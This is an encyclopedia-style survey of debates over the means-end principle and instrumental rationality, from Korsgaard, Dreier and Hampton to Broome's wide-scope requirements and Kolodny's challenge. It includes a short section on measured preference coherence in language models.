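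He develops the argument with Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer. A woman wears a device that gives her electric shocks, and she gets $100,000 each time she irreversibly turns it up one setting. She can barely tell adjacent settings apart, so she always prefers the next setting and the money. But at the highest settings she is in agony and would gladly return all the money to be rid of the device.

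Her preferences form a long cycle, so they would be irrational by Gustafsson's argument, which he extends to cycles of any length. Tenenbaum thinks that each preference can be reasonable and that her mistake would be to keep acting on them. If decision theory applied, there would have to be a last setting at which she could permissibly stop. But suppose someone with back pain is already suffering as much as she would at that setting, and a company offers him $100,000 for a single increase that he can't feel. It is hard to believe that accepting would be irrational.

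The disagreement comes down to whether an agent may choose against its preference at the moment of choice. Gustafsson's arguments work only if it may not. The example of the cook makes this hard to accept, because switching off the radio seems perfectly sensible. Gustafsson could say that the cook must prefer the cake all things considered, but that preference doesn't explain why she stops now rather than a second later.

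Tenenbaum can still use much of decision theory. Some ends come with their own rankings. For someone building a house, brick is better than straw, and for someone seeking money, more is nearly always better. He thinks expected utility works best in such cases. Even then, he allows people to prefer a certain million to a risky chance of more, because knowing that you will get the money is different from trying to get it.

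In Tenenbaum's theory, the stamp collector's failure is simply pursuing an end without pursuing the means. He also doubts that giving up the end is always enough to make an agent ideally rational. Two cowards set out to find the Holy Grail and learn that a murderous rabbit is in the way. Sticker keeps the goal but never goes near the rabbit. Shifter drops the goal at once, as she does whenever danger appears. Only Sticker violates the means-end principle, but Tenenbaum thinks Shifter also falls short of ideal rationality, because cowardice limits her ability to pursue whatever ends she sets herself. Broome later defended the wide-scope requirement that Shifter meets.

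All this supports the standard claim without requiring complete or transitive preferences, but it doesn't establish the authority claim. Tenenbaum says it might be stupid of him to want a monument to the philosopher Jakob Fries in his backyard, but his theory is only about whether he pursues that goal coherently and efficiently.

### Coherence in language models

The behavioural claim is partly empirical, and researchers have tested something close to it on large language models. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and told them to answer only "A" or "B". They repeated the questions with the order reversed and fitted a utility function to each model's answers.

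Models with higher scores on a standard knowledge test had more coherent preferences. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected from random choice. The utilities that larger models assigned to lotteries were also closer to the expected utilities of the prizes. The results for completeness are harder to interpret, because the researchers measured how decisively models chose, and a model that could answer only "A" or "B" had no way to report that it couldn't compare the options.

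Greater capability didn't bring every kind of consistency. When Mazeika and colleagues offered models $1,000 now or a different sum up to 60 months later, the choices of larger models fitted a hyperbolic discount curve better, and an exponential one worse, than those of smaller models. An agent that keeps discounting hyperbolically can prefer a larger, later sum when both sums are far off, then switch to the smaller one as it gets close.

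Two experiments come closer to testing means-end reasoning. In 20 scenarios, each with two starting points that led to better or worse outcomes with different probabilities, larger models increasingly valued the starting points according to where they led. The effect disappeared when the probabilities were unrealistic. When models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum, the largest named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Both experiments measured only stated choices, in models available by early 2025. A model could rank the routes to an outcome correctly and still, like the collector, fail to take any of them.

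## Whether the means-end principle can rest on desire (1997–1998)

A theory of consistent preferences does not explain why an agent should care about being consistent, and the same question arises about the means-end principle. Followers of Hume can answer that agents generally want to get what they want, and that perhaps this desire gives them reason to take the means. The stamp collector would then have reason to write its letter because it wants its projects to succeed. Finlay mentions that evolution might explain why everyone has such a desire, but an agent could still lack it. If the principle depends on this desire, an agent without it makes no mistake when it ignores the means to its ends.

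The 1997 collection *Ethics and Practical Reason* included two papers arguing that no desire can support the means-end principle. In its *Introduction*, Cullity and Gaut (1997) explain why moral philosophers care about such arguments. If claims about what we ought to do are claims about reasons, as many people think, then ethics needs a theory of practical reason.

### Korsgaard on a rule that nobody could break

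Most philosophers agree that reason requires us to take the means to our ends, but they disagree about whether it also requires us to be moral or prudent. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, first published in the 1997 collection, Korsgaard (2008) asks what makes even the means-end requirement binding.

Her argument against the Humean answer relies on the condition that a norm can guide an agent only if the agent could break it. Breaking a norm of reason is different from getting the facts wrong. In *The Myth of Egoism*, Korsgaard (1999) gives an example much like that of the woman with the petrol. Someone who makes a martini with white vinegar, thinking it is vodka, has only made a mistake of fact. To act irrationally, she would have to go wrong by her own judgment.

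Korsgaard argues that Hume leaves no room for failing to take the means to one's end. On her reading, he takes a person's end to be whatever she wants most, and judges what she wants most by what she does. Suppose the collector spends the day sorting its duplicates instead of writing. By this test, it wanted to sort duplicates more than it wanted to complete the collection, so it took the means to its strongest desire. The same would be true whatever it did. Similarly, if a woman resolves to ride a roller coaster to overcome her fear but walks away in terror, the test implies that she wanted most to walk away. Since she couldn't have failed to follow the means-end principle, it couldn't have guided her.

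Korsgaard says that on such a view, we no longer recommend anything when we say "ought". If I tell you that you really ought to see a dentist about your tooth, I am only predicting that you would be motivated to go if you understood what the visit would do for you.

To allow that an agent can violate the instrumental principle, a Humean has to distinguish the agent's ends from whatever it happens to pursue. Korsgaard considers two ways to do this. The Humean could say that an agent's ends are what it has *reason* to want, but this openly introduces a norm for ends. Or he could say that its ends are what it *really* wants, as opposed to whatever tempts it at the moment. He must then add that the agent ought to pursue what it really wants even when it is about to do something else. The instrumental principle doesn't include that claim, since it requires agents to take the means to their ends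 but doesn't specify which of two competing desires should count as an end.

Korsgaard thinks the word "really" hides the extra norm. People say that a heroin addict doesn't really want the heroin, although in one sense he obviously does. She suspects they mean that it is irrational for him to want it, which is a view about his ends. Telling agents to maximize the overall satisfaction of their desires doesn't avoid the difficulty, because this may require sacrificing a particular desire, and an agent in the grip of that desire can ask why it should do so.

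### From authority over means to authority over ends

In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, Korsgaard concludes that the instrumental principle "cannot stand alone". An agent can be required to take the means to an end only if something gives that end authority. Following Kant, she finds this authority in the agent's autonomy, its capacity to give laws to itself. When the collector decides to complete its collection, it commits itself to treating the collection as a reason for doing what completing it involves, which is more than noticing a strong desire. If it then doesn't write, it fails to honour this commitment. Her later theory of agency develops this idea.

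She also rejects the traditional rationalist view, on which it is simply true that agents ought to take the means to their ends. This view has difficulty explaining how such a truth could move anyone. The collector could believe it as firmly as it believes that the dealer closes at five, and still not write.

Korsgaard's argument against Hume works if he did define ends by conduct, but her positive conclusion is harder to accept. Hill's wide-scope principle requires the collector to write or give up the collection, and it can apply even if the collection is worthless, so it is unclear why the end must have authority. Korsgaard can answer that if the collector counts as having given up its end whenever it fails to write, Hill's principle is also impossible to break. Something must therefore keep the end in place while the agent is tempted, but that could be a psychological fact, such as an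 intention that persists through a moment of fear, rather than a norm in favour of the end.

Even if ends do need authority, the agent's own decision might provide it, and an agent can decide in favour of stamps. Korsgaard makes the stronger claim that there can be no requirement to take the means unless there are also *required* ends. That would be a form of the content claim, and it doesn't follow from the failure of the Humean account of means. *The Self-Sufficiency of Instrumental Reason* takes the opposite position and defends Kant's hypothetical imperatives without appeal to required ends. Korsgaard's view may also fit Kant poorly. *The normative source of Kantian hypothetical imperatives* objects that if hypothetical and categorical imperatives both come from self-legislating agency, Kant can no longer call hypothetical imperatives analytic and categorical ones synthetic, and that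 instrumental norms become confused with moral ones.

*Practical Nihilism* raises a more general objection. Korsgaard attacks the middle position that there are instrumental norms but no others. For each reason an instrumentalist gives against further norms, such as norms of self-interest, a nihilist has a matching reason against instrumental norms. This gives the instrumentalist a reason to change his position, but he could either accept norms for ends or give up practical norms altogether. Korsgaard's argument therefore leads to norms for ends only if nihilism is ruled out.

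### Dreier and the Tortoise

James Dreier's paper in the same collection, "Humean Doubts about the Practical Justification of Morality", borrows a puzzle from Lewis Carroll. In "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (1895), the Tortoise accepts two premises from geometry:

- (A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.

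Achilles wants the Tortoise to infer from premises A and B that two sides of a triangle are equal to each other (Z). The Tortoise asks what would force it to accept Z if it accepted A and B but doubted that Z followed. Achilles proposes another premise, C, that if A and B are true then Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C and asks what would force it to go from A, B and C to Z. Achilles now needs a premise D, that if A, B and C are true then Z must be true, then another premise about those four, and never reaches Z. The usual lesson is that reasoning takes rules of inference as well as premises, and that adding a rule to the list of premises doesn't make anyone follow it.

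Dreier applies this to desires. He considers a rule that tells you to do something if you desire a result and believe that doing it will bring the result about. Suppose the stamp collector doesn't accept this rule, and we try to bring it round by adding desires:

1. The collector wants to complete its collection and believes that it must write to do so. It isn't moved to write.
2. We give it a desire to follow the means-end rule. It believes that it must write to follow the rule. It still isn't moved to write.
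3. We give it a desire to act on its desire to follow the rule. It believes that it must write to do this too, and nothing changes.

At each step the collector has a new desire and a new belief about how to satisfy that desire, but the same combination failed to move the collector before. The new desire would help only if the collector already took the means to what it desired. Dreier concludes that the means-end rule can't get its force from a desire. If the rule binds anyone, it binds them whatever they want, which makes it a categorical imperative in Kant's sense.

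Someone might instead give the collector a strong desire to write this letter. It might then write the letter without needing to see it as a means to anything. But it would be writing for the sake of writing, and its desire for the last stamp would have played no part. If it had to fetch a pen first, the original problem would come back, because fetching the pen is a means to writing.

Dreier's argument works best against an agent that never connects its desires with the means to them. Such an agent is hard to imagine, because if it never did anything towards completing a collection, we would have little reason to think it wanted one. The stamp collector may take the means to most of its ends and fail only with this letter. In that case another desire could well make a difference. If a friend offered it a rare stamp for writing to the dealer today, it might write at once. But the offer would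 only change what the collector did, not explain why it was already making a mistake before the offer, so the general point still holds.

Dreier shows that if the collector ought to take the means to its ends, no desire of the collector's explains why. This doesn't show that the means-end rule is binding, because a nihilist can agree and still deny that the collector ought to take the means. Similarly, Carroll's puzzle suggests that a rule of inference isn't one more premise, but it doesn't establish that anyone ought to reason by the rule.

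### One exceptional norm, or the first of many

Korsgaard and Dreier both deny that the means-end principle rests on desire, but they draw opposite conclusions about morality. Korsgaard thinks a requirement to take the means to one's ends presupposes norms for the ends themselves. Dreier thinks the means-end principle has a special status that moral norms may lack.

He defends this status by comparing what it would be like to reject the means-end rule with what it would be like to reject morality. Showing an agent what its actions would achieve gives it a reason to act only if it accepts the means-end rule, so accepting the rule is a condition of having ordinary reasons at all. Rejecting morality is less drastic, because a cheat who sees no reason to be honest can still see a reason to catch his train, and we can still reason with him about how to catch it. A sceptic about morality can therefore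 accept the means-end rule as one categorical imperative and consistently ask why he should accept a second.

This removes an easy argument for morality. Some Kantians hold that a Humean who admits one norm that binds regardless of desire has no principled ground for rejecting others. Dreier supplies one, because on his view the means-end principle is the only demand that every agent with reasons must meet. A collector that cares only about stamps meets it by reliably taking the means to its ends. On Korsgaard's view, however, the collector's commitment to stamps already depends on something that would commit it to other ends.

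Dreier's distinction seems the safer of the two, because it doesn't depend on the disputed step from means to required ends. But it explains less than it may appear to, because the fact that we must accept the means-end rule in order to have reasons doesn't show that we have a reason to accept it. Similarly, chess players must accept the rules for moving the pieces before they can have any strategic reasons, but this doesn't show that they ought to be playing chess.

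### Hampton on instrumental norms and science

In *The Authority of Reason* (1998), published two years after her death, Jean Hampton used instrumental norms to challenge a common argument against moral norms. Many philosophers want ethics to fit a scientific picture of the world, which describes what exists and what causes what. They see no place in that picture for demands with authority over everyone, so they reject moral norms of that kind. But they keep instrumental norms, which seem to involve only desires and causes.

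Hampton replied that instrumental norms have the same mysterious feature. The collector's desire for stamps is a psychological fact, and it is a causal fact that a letter would secure the last one. But the claim that the collector *ought* to write goes beyond both. In a passage that Finlay quotes, she argues that a hypothetical "ought", however much it depends on a desire, is "still not the same as a desire". The desire determines whether the imperative applies but doesn't explain why it has force. The collector also can't cancel the imperative by ceasing to care about rationality. If this kind of authority is too strange for science, we must reject instrumental norms along with moral ones. Otherwise, science gives no reason to reject moral norms.

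A critic could answer that instrumental norms are no stranger than the rules of logic, which scientists follow all the time. Hampton can accept the comparison. If scientists ought to draw valid conclusions, then the scientific picture already includes a norm, and science would have to accommodate logical norms as well as instrumental ones.

The argument doesn't establish that any norm has authority. Hampton described such authority as "metaphysically occult", and someone who finds it incredible can reject moral and instrumental norms together. Her account of instrumental rationality is also unusual. She thinks it requires willing the end that is best or strongest in the circumstances, which means staying committed to that end through action. An irrational agent wants the end that it recognises as best but fails to will it. On this account, the collector is at fault for never willing its collection,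 rather than for willing it without writing. Finlay objects that this is no longer the familiar principle about taking means to whatever ends one has, and that no Humean would accept it as obvious. But Hampton's comparison with morality, which is the more important part of her argument, doesn't depend on this account.

### Two replies from moral error theorists

Hampton's argument most threatens moral error theorists, who hold that moral judgements presuppose an authority that nothing has. Most of them still want to say that people have reason to take an umbrella when it rains, and they have defended this in two ways.

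Jonas Olson, in *Moral Error Theory* (2014), treats instrumental reasons as plain facts about means. The collector's having a reason to write just means that writing would help satisfy its desire for a complete set. Olson rejects only *irreducibly* normative reasons, which count in favour of an action in a way that we can't explain in other terms. He thinks moral judgements need such reasons, but advice about umbrellas and stamps doesn't. On this view, Hampton's dilemma fails because instrumental reasons have no mysterious authority.

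This gives up the authority claim. If the collector knows that the letter would secure the stamp, it already knows everything that Olson's instrumental "ought" conveys, and it ignores no further demand by not writing. Similarly, on the thin reading of Black's chess argument, Fischer "should" move his queen only in the sense that mating requires it. Hampton could object that Olson has changed the subject instead of answering her argument, and Olson could reply that ordinary advice has only ever needed this thin sense.

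Richard Joyce takes the other approach in *The Myth of Morality* (2001), arguing that we can't step outside practical rationality as we can other systems of rules. He imagines Celadus, whom the Romans have forced to fight as a gladiator. The rules forbid throwing sand in an opponent's eyes. Celadus breaks them if he throws sand, but he can sensibly ask why he should care, particularly if throwing it would save his life. People can ask the same about etiquette and, Joyce thinks, about morality. But someone who asks why he should do what practical rationality recommends is asking for a reason to act, and so is already relying on practical rationality.

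Joyce keeps more of the authority of instrumental norms than Olson does, but he comes closer to giving Hampton what she wanted. He accepts a norm that people can't escape by changing their desires, so he has to explain why it is less objectionable than a moral norm. His explanation is that people can question morality without relying on it. This difference is real, but it concerns which questions make sense, and doesn't explain where the authority of practical rationality comes from or how it fits into nature. The argument also applies only to those who ask for a reason to be rational, and the stamp collector has failed to write without asking for one.

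### Hubin on reasons that need no ground

Hubin's *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality* (2001) gives the fullest Humean answer to Korsgaard. He first questions whether a norm must be possible to violate. In Milgram's obedience experiments, an experimenter told volunteers to give a stranger electric shocks that were actually fake. A volunteer who refused because one shouldn't harm innocent people was guided by that norm, even though no button he could press would have harmed anyone.

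Hubin finds a better test in a king from *The Little Prince*, who boasts that the sun obeys him. When the prince asks for a sunset, the king consults an almanac and promises to command one at about twenty to eight that evening. His commands are empty because he fits them to what will happen anyway. A theory of rationality would be empty in the same way if we inferred an agent's ends from its behaviour and then prescribed the behaviour that serves those ends.

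Hubin agrees with Korsgaard that such a theory would be worthless, but blames the doctrine that preferences are only choices or dispositions to choose. Arnold visits a spa that charges a dollar to enter each room. He pays for the jacuzzi, then the sauna, then the pool, then the jacuzzi again. Like the academic who bought back her original contract, he has paid to return to where he started, but he has simply enjoyed an evening at the spa. Behaviour alone can't distinguish the two cases, so a Humean needs some other account of what agents want.

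Hubin's own account takes an agent's ends to be what it values for its own sake. This allows an agent to fail in several ways, which he illustrates with Amelia and her overbearing mother:

- Amelia keeps saying things that start arguments, although she doesn't want arguments. Her conduct works against her ends.
- She tries to keep the peace, believing that this will lead to a healthier relationship, when only standing up for herself would. What she pursues works against her ends.
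- She values a healthy relationship that she can't achieve without giving up everything else, and keeps spending effort on it that she knows is wasted. She then has reason to get rid of the end itself, because it stops her achieving others.

By Korsgaard's standard, the second case is only a mistake of fact, like drinking the vinegar, and Hubin grants that it needn't show a failure of rationality. The third case helps Hubin more, because Amelia knows her efforts are hopeless. The stamp collector is another such case. It values a complete set whether or not it writes today, so its inaction doesn't show that it has some other end. Hubin has therefore answered the charge that no Humean can allow for instrumental irrationality.

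Korsgaard's deeper complaint was that a Humean needs a norm that agents should pursue what they value. Hubin replies that this norm is the Humean theory itself, not an addition to it. But he recognises that the familiar worry about transmission remains. The worry is that if ends can't pass on reasons unless there are reasons for them, and ultimate ends can't be assessed as rational or irrational in themselves, then no one has any reason to do anything.

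Hubin denies that there must be reasons for ends, using an analogy from the philosophy of law. A court order is valid because of a statute, and the statute is valid because of some more basic law. This chain has to stop somewhere. Hans Kelsen thought that we must presuppose the validity of the most basic law. H. L. A. Hart argued that the basic rule is neither valid nor invalid, since it provides the test of validity and exists because people accept it. Asking whether it is valid makes as little sense as asking whether the standard metre bar in Paris is really a metre long. Hubin thinks an agent's ultimate values are likewise brute facts that are neither rational nor irrational. On his view, calling an action rationally advisable just means that it stands in the right relation to those values.

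Warren Quinn had raised a difficulty for views like this. He imagined being disposed to turn on any radio he saw that was off, though not in order to hear anything, and he couldn't see how this gave him any reason to turn radios on. Hubin answers that being disposed to do something isn't the same as valuing it, since people are disposed to fall asleep in meetings without valuing it. But even if someone with this disposition also regretted missing a radio and felt pleased when he turned one on, Quinn could still ask why any of this gave him a reason. Hubin would then have to say that it is a mistake to look for a ground beneath the agent's values.

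Hubin acknowledges that his view involves a "lowering of expectations". When he says an agent has a reason to act, he means only that the action best promotes the agent's ends, which leaves open what the agent should do, all things considered. He would urge people with Nazi values to act against their reasons in this sense. He adds that some people may find such assessments uninteresting, and that "disinterest cannot be refuted".

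This supports a version of the standard claim. The collector falls short by a standard built from its own values, so it is more closely connected to that standard than to Jacob's treehouse rules. But the authority claim concerns what the collector really ought to do, and Hubin's account deliberately leaves that to other kinds of assessment. The standard's basis in the collector's values may explain why the collector usually cares about meeting it, but doesn't give the collector a further reason to care when it doesn't.

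### Finlay's denial that there is a norm to break

Where Hubin loosens Korsgaard's condition that a norm must be breakable, Finlay accepts it. He adds that it must be reasonable to expect agents to obey a command of reason, so that no one could intelligibly challenge it. He then argues that no version of the instrumental norm meets both conditions, by trying to state it in a way that does:

- *Take any means to what you desire.* This is unreasonable, because some means are impossible or unknown to the agent, and one is often enough.
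- *Take the means you believe necessary to what you desire.* This is still unreasonable. Someone who tries, but trips because his shoelaces are tied together, is clumsy and not irrational. The only means might also be a crime.
- *Try to take those means or stop desiring the end.* Someone might value world peace and think that only killing half the world's population would achieve it. She needn't stop valuing peace.
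- *Intend the means you believe necessary or stop intending the end.* This is reasonable, because intending an end involves a commitment that merely desiring it doesn't.

Finlay argues that nobody can break the last version, the means-end principle. To intend an end is to intend to act so as to bring it about, and that includes intending the necessary means, whatever they may be. It is harder to show that it includes intending a particular means, such as writing a letter, because people don't intend everything that they know their actions amount to. If you turn on a light to avoid stepping on a kitten, knowing that it will also startle the fish, you intend to turn on the light but not to startle the fish.

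Finlay answers that an intention works like automatic targeting, keeping an agent's deliberation directed at a result. If you believe that turning on the light is necessary for your end, your deliberation must be directed at turning it on to reach that end. It doesn't have to be directed at startling the fish. As long as you keep the end and the belief, your deliberation will be directed at turning on the light, which is what Finlay thinks it is to intend to turn it on.

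He then reinterprets the standard examples of irrationality. A smoker who has resolved to quit may think that one more cigarette won't prevent him from quitting tomorrow, so abstaining now isn't a necessary means. If he has resolved never to smoke again and smokes anyway, he has given up that resolution, at least for the moment, though he may still wish he could keep it. The woman who flees the roller coaster no longer intends to ride it. Finlay would likewise say that the stamp collector has given up its end, stopped attending to its belief, or only ever wished for a complete set.

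This awkwardly implies that the collector in the original example couldn't exist. Finlay says that he can't imagine someone who intends never to smoke again while knowingly lighting up, but others find such cases familiar. His argument also seems to assume that an intention always directs deliberation. An intention might instead be a disposition to pursue the means that panic or fatigue sometimes blocks, just as a fragile glass packed in foam is still fragile even though it doesn't break when dropped. The agent would then still have the intention but fail to act on it.

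Finlay considers a related case where strong emotion makes someone overlook an intention that she still has in the way we have beliefs while asleep. He replies that this may be a failure of memory, or that she may not really have the intention then. He also denies that past resolutions can settle the matter. As a child he might have resolved never to make his own children eat vegetables, and never consciously changed his mind, but he isn't irrational if he now insists that his daughter eat hers. This is a good reply to the view that any past resolution binds until one revokes it, but it doesn't help with the collector, whose goal hasn't changed since this morning.

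Finlay accepts that people can act irrationally in the everyday sense. A footballer who loses his temper and commits a foul that costs his team the game has acted on a passing impulse against his stable desires, and we can criticise him from the point of view of those desires. Finlay also accepts instrumental "oughts", which his end-relative account explains. On his view, the demand to take the means comes from the desire for the end itself. Failing to get the stamp matters from the perspective of wanting the stamp. Finlay doesn't derive the rule from a separate desire to be rational, so he avoids Dreier's regress. But such an "ought" then has authority for an agent only so far as the agent cares about that end. The general principle that agents ought to take the means to their ends summarises these relative "oughts" and has no authority of its own.

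So Finlay rejects the authority claim, and also the standard claim, because he thinks the supposed mistake is impossible. His own view is stronger than the behavioural claim but less informative. He holds that every agent that intends an end must intend the means it believes necessary, however limited its abilities. But we can't infer from this how long an agent will keep an end once the means become unpleasant, because on his account an agent that stops intending the means has already stopped intending the end.

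## Whether one ought to avoid means-end incoherence (from 1999)

Few philosophers share Finlay's view that nobody can break the means-end principle. Since the late 1990s, the others have argued over which requirement the stamp collector violates and whether anyone ought to comply with it. One objection to saying that the collector ought to write because its intention to complete the collection gives it a reason to is that a burglar's intention would likewise give the burglar a reason to burgle.

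### The thief and the alarm

A thief intends to burgle a house tonight and believes he will manage it only if he intends to cut the alarm. If intending an end gives an agent a reason to take the means, the thief has a reason to cut the alarm, and he created it just by deciding on the burglary. Philosophers call this problem bootstrapping, and Michael Bratman discussed it in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). Broome (2005), in *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?*, finds it "not credible" that adopting an end could create a reason. Calling the reason weak doesn't help much. Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, insists that someone who plans to kill an innocent person has no reason at all to buy poison.

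Yet bad ends don't excuse incoherence. In *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, Wallace (2001) describes people who decide at midnight, against their better judgement, to get a bottle of rum, and then track down the one shop in town selling it, which he calls "cleverness". They don't believe they have good reason to buy rum, but if they were determined to have it and still refused to go to the shop, they would be irrational in a further way. An account of the means-end principle therefore has to cover ends that the agent shouldn't have or doesn't approve of, without turning those ends into reasons.

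John Broome proposed such an account in 1999. Broome (1999), in *Normative Requirements*, argued that philosophers make mistakes by confusing reasons with what he called normative requirements, which govern correct reasoning. The difference depends on where the "ought" goes. Let I(e) mean that an agent intends the end, I(m) that it intends the means, and B that it believes it will achieve the end only if it intends the means. O stands for "ought". The narrow-scope form of the principle is

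(I(e) & B) → O(I(m)),

and the wide-scope form is

O((I(e) & B) → I(m)).

The thief has both the intention and the belief, so the narrow form implies that he ought to intend to cut the alarm. The wide form doesn't imply this, because its "ought" applies to the whole conditional. It requires him to avoid the combination of intending the burglary, holding the belief and not intending to cut the alarm. He can do that by giving up the burglary, as in Hill's reading of Kant.

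Beliefs show why we can't simply move the "ought" from a whole conditional to its consequent. On Broome's view, if one proposition implies another, you ought, if you believe the first, to believe the second. If it followed that you ought to believe whatever your beliefs imply, it would also follow that you ought to believe everything you already believe, however foolish, because every proposition implies itself. When your beliefs imply something absurd, you may do better to drop one of them.

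The wide-scope principle does not require an agent to keep its ends. Similarly, *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) argues that instrumental rationality does not require artificial agents to preserve their goals.

### When the end cannot be given up

Broome's solution relies on the thief's having another way out. Kieran Setiya, drawing on earlier work by Patricia Greenspan, asked what happens if he doesn't. Suppose the thief is so obsessed with the burglary that he can't abandon it, and the alarm is so obviously in his way that he can't stop believing he has to deal with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* sets out the difficulty, which in the thief's case runs like this:

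1. The thief ought to give up the burglary, give up his belief about the alarm, or intend to cut the alarm.
2. He can't give up the burglary or the belief.
3. So he can do what he ought only by intending to cut the alarm.
4. If someone ought to do something, he ought to take the necessary means to it.
5. So the thief ought to intend to cut the alarm.

This is the conclusion that the wide-scope form was supposed to block. A defender could reject step 4, but we use that sort of principle to tell someone who ought to visit a patient that she ought to catch the bus. In *Defending the Wide-Scope Approach to Instrumental Reason*, Way argues that serious objections to the approach depend on an assumption about the reasons behind the requirement, and that defenders of the approach can reject this assumption. Bratman's account of those reasons, discussed below, is one attempt to show that step 1 fails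 for an agent who is stuck.

Raz thinks the trouble arises even if the thief can still abandon the burglary. Suppose the thief has a reason to avoid the incoherent combination. Cutting the alarm would avoid it, so he has a reason to cut the alarm. He has just as much reason to abandon the burglary, and once he does either, his reason to do the other lapses. But until then, his intention to commit the burglary gives him a reason to cut the alarm. Raz concedes that it doesn't follow that the thief *ought* to cut it, since other considerations may favour giving up the burglary. But he objects that Broome and Wallace also wanted to avoid the conclusion that the thief has a reason to cut it.

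Broome answered with a counterexample. Suppose you have a reason not to feel hungry this afternoon. Eating the lunch in front of you would prevent hunger, and so would killing yourself. Broome thinks you plainly have no reason to kill yourself, and concludes that a reason to bring something about can't be a reason for every way of bringing it about. In *Instrumental Rationality: A Reprise* (2005), Raz replied that whether you have a reason for an action doesn't depend on how strong the reasons against it are. On his view, you may have a reason to kill yourself in this case, but one so heavily outweighed that mentioning it would be misleading.

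This reply weakens his own objection. If we can accept a tiny, outweighed reason to die in order to avoid hunger, we can also accept a tiny, outweighed reason for the thief to cut the alarm. Mark Schroeder made this point, and it seems right. Raz has still shown that Broome is inconsistent if Broome says both that there is a reason to be coherent and that ends never generate reasons. But someone who cares more about the first claim could give up the second.

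Another objection is that the wide-scope form treats all ways of becoming coherent alike. The collector could satisfy the requirement by writing its letter, giving up its collection, or talking itself into believing that a second dealer has the stamp. But changing a belief about dealers to avoid writing a letter looks like wishful thinking. A defender can reply that wishful thinking breaks a separate rule, about evidence, and that the means-end principle doesn't have to forbid every bad way of complying with it.

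### How reasons pass from ends to means

If the collector's intention doesn't give it a reason to write, perhaps the worth of the finished collection does. We could then leave coherence out of it and say that reasons pass from worthwhile ends to the means. But it is surprisingly hard to say how. Two principles look harmless:

- Necessity: if there is a reason to do something, there is some reason to do whatever is necessary for doing it.
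- Sufficiency: if there is a reason to do something, there is some reason to do whatever is sufficient for doing it.

Together they imply that if there is a reason to do anything, there is a reason to do everything. For example, if the collector has a reason to write to the dealer, the collector would also have a reason to do anything else, such as burn down the dealer's shop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the argument to Ryan Millsap.

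1. There is a reason to write.
2. The collector can't write without its being true that it writes or burns down the shop. So by Necessity, there is a reason to write or burn down the shop.
3. Burning down the shop is sufficient for writing or burning down the shop. So by Sufficiency, there is a reason to burn down the shop.

Nothing in the argument depends on the fire. It would work equally well for eating the album or invading Belgium.

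The weak point is probably step 2. "Writing or burning down the shop" isn't something the collector does in order to write, so it isn't a means in any ordinary sense. Raz rejects the step on more general grounds, denying that a reason to do one thing is ever automatically a reason to do either that thing or another. He has to deny this because his argument against Broome uses something close to Sufficiency. He can accept that a reason to satisfy an "either-or" requirement is a reason for each way of satisfying it, provided that such requirements can't be derived from a reason to do only one of the options.

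Even without this argument, the simple principles need repair. Kenny has a reason to bake a loaf and a cake for a display about Marie Antoinette, so he has a reason to bake a loaf. Baking a giant loaf would be enough for that, but it would leave no flour for the cake. In another case, a doctor is about to give a patient a drug that will relieve his pain. A second drug would neutralise the first and then combine with it to form a third that relieves the pain just as well. Giving the second drug would help bring about the relief, but the doctor has no reason to give it, however cheap it is.

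There is also an apparent counterexample to the principle that if you ought to do something, you ought to take the necessary means to it. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter imagined Professor Procrastinate, who ought to review a book and can do so only if he accepts the commission. But if he accepts, he almost certainly won't write the review. It is therefore doubtful that he ought to accept, though a colleague who reliably finishes her reviews should. Benjamin Kiesewetter defends the principle by pointing out that if Procrastinate ought both to accept and write, and also ought to decline, he can't do everything he ought to do.

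Raz offers a more careful "facilitative principle". When we have an undefeated reason to do something, we have a reason to follow any one, but only one, of the plans open to us that would make it possible. Suppose you could see one of three good films tonight, and the first two are equally good and better than the third. You have a reason to buy a ticket for either of the first two, but no reason to buy both, and no reason to buy one for the third. Nor does a reason to visit your grandmother on Easter Island today give you a reason to buy a plane ticket if all flights are grounded.

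On this principle, the reasons don't depend on what the agent aims at. Raz's Annabel cares only about her career, not her two-year-old child. She has a reason to feed the child, so she has a reason to buy food, even though feeding the child isn't one of her ends. But the thief presumably has no undefeated reason to burgle the house, so on this principle he has no reason to cut the alarm.

Raz does let ends make some difference, and one of his examples is stamp collecting. Buying a rare stamp has little point for someone who doesn't collect, but a collector has a reason to buy it because it contributes to a pursuit. He suggests that we all have conditional reasons of this kind, and that adopting a goal activates them, but only if the goal is worth pursuing. So the collector's choice of hobby helps explain the reason to buy the stamp only if stamp collecting is worthwhile. The reason therefore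 depends partly on what is valuable, which an agent can't settle by having ends and reasoning about them.

### Kolodny's challenge

In "Why Be Rational?" (2005), Niko Kolodny asked what reason we have to be coherent as such. A reason to write the letter wouldn't answer this question, because an agent might have that reason whether or not it was incoherent. Nor would a reason to be *disposed* to coherence, since a habit can be good to have without being good to exercise every time. Kolodny later questioned whether the habit helps people do what they have reason to do. For example, a thief with this habit may cut alarms because that is a means to stealing.

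There is also reason to expect that no one could answer him. The collector's incoherence involves a belief as well as intentions, so a reason to avoid it would have to bear on both. But reasons for belief are usually evidence that the belief is true, whereas reasons for intentions concern what is good or desirable about acting on them. It is hard to think of a single consideration that could be a reason of both kinds. Constitutivists answer that being an agent already commits one to coherence, so asking for a further reason would be misplaced.

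Kolodny then had to explain why the demand *seems* to bind. When we tell someone she is being irrational, we appear to be giving her advice, and when we notice incoherence in ourselves, we feel pressed to resolve it. On his Transparency Account, this pressure comes from the agent's beliefs about her reasons. Suppose the collector notices its incoherence and concludes that it has most reason to write. It then seems to itself to have a reason to write, and the feeling of being bound is nothing more than this. An observer who calls it irrational is pointing out what it already thinks it ought to do. If the collector is wrong about that, it seems to itself to have a reason that it doesn't have.

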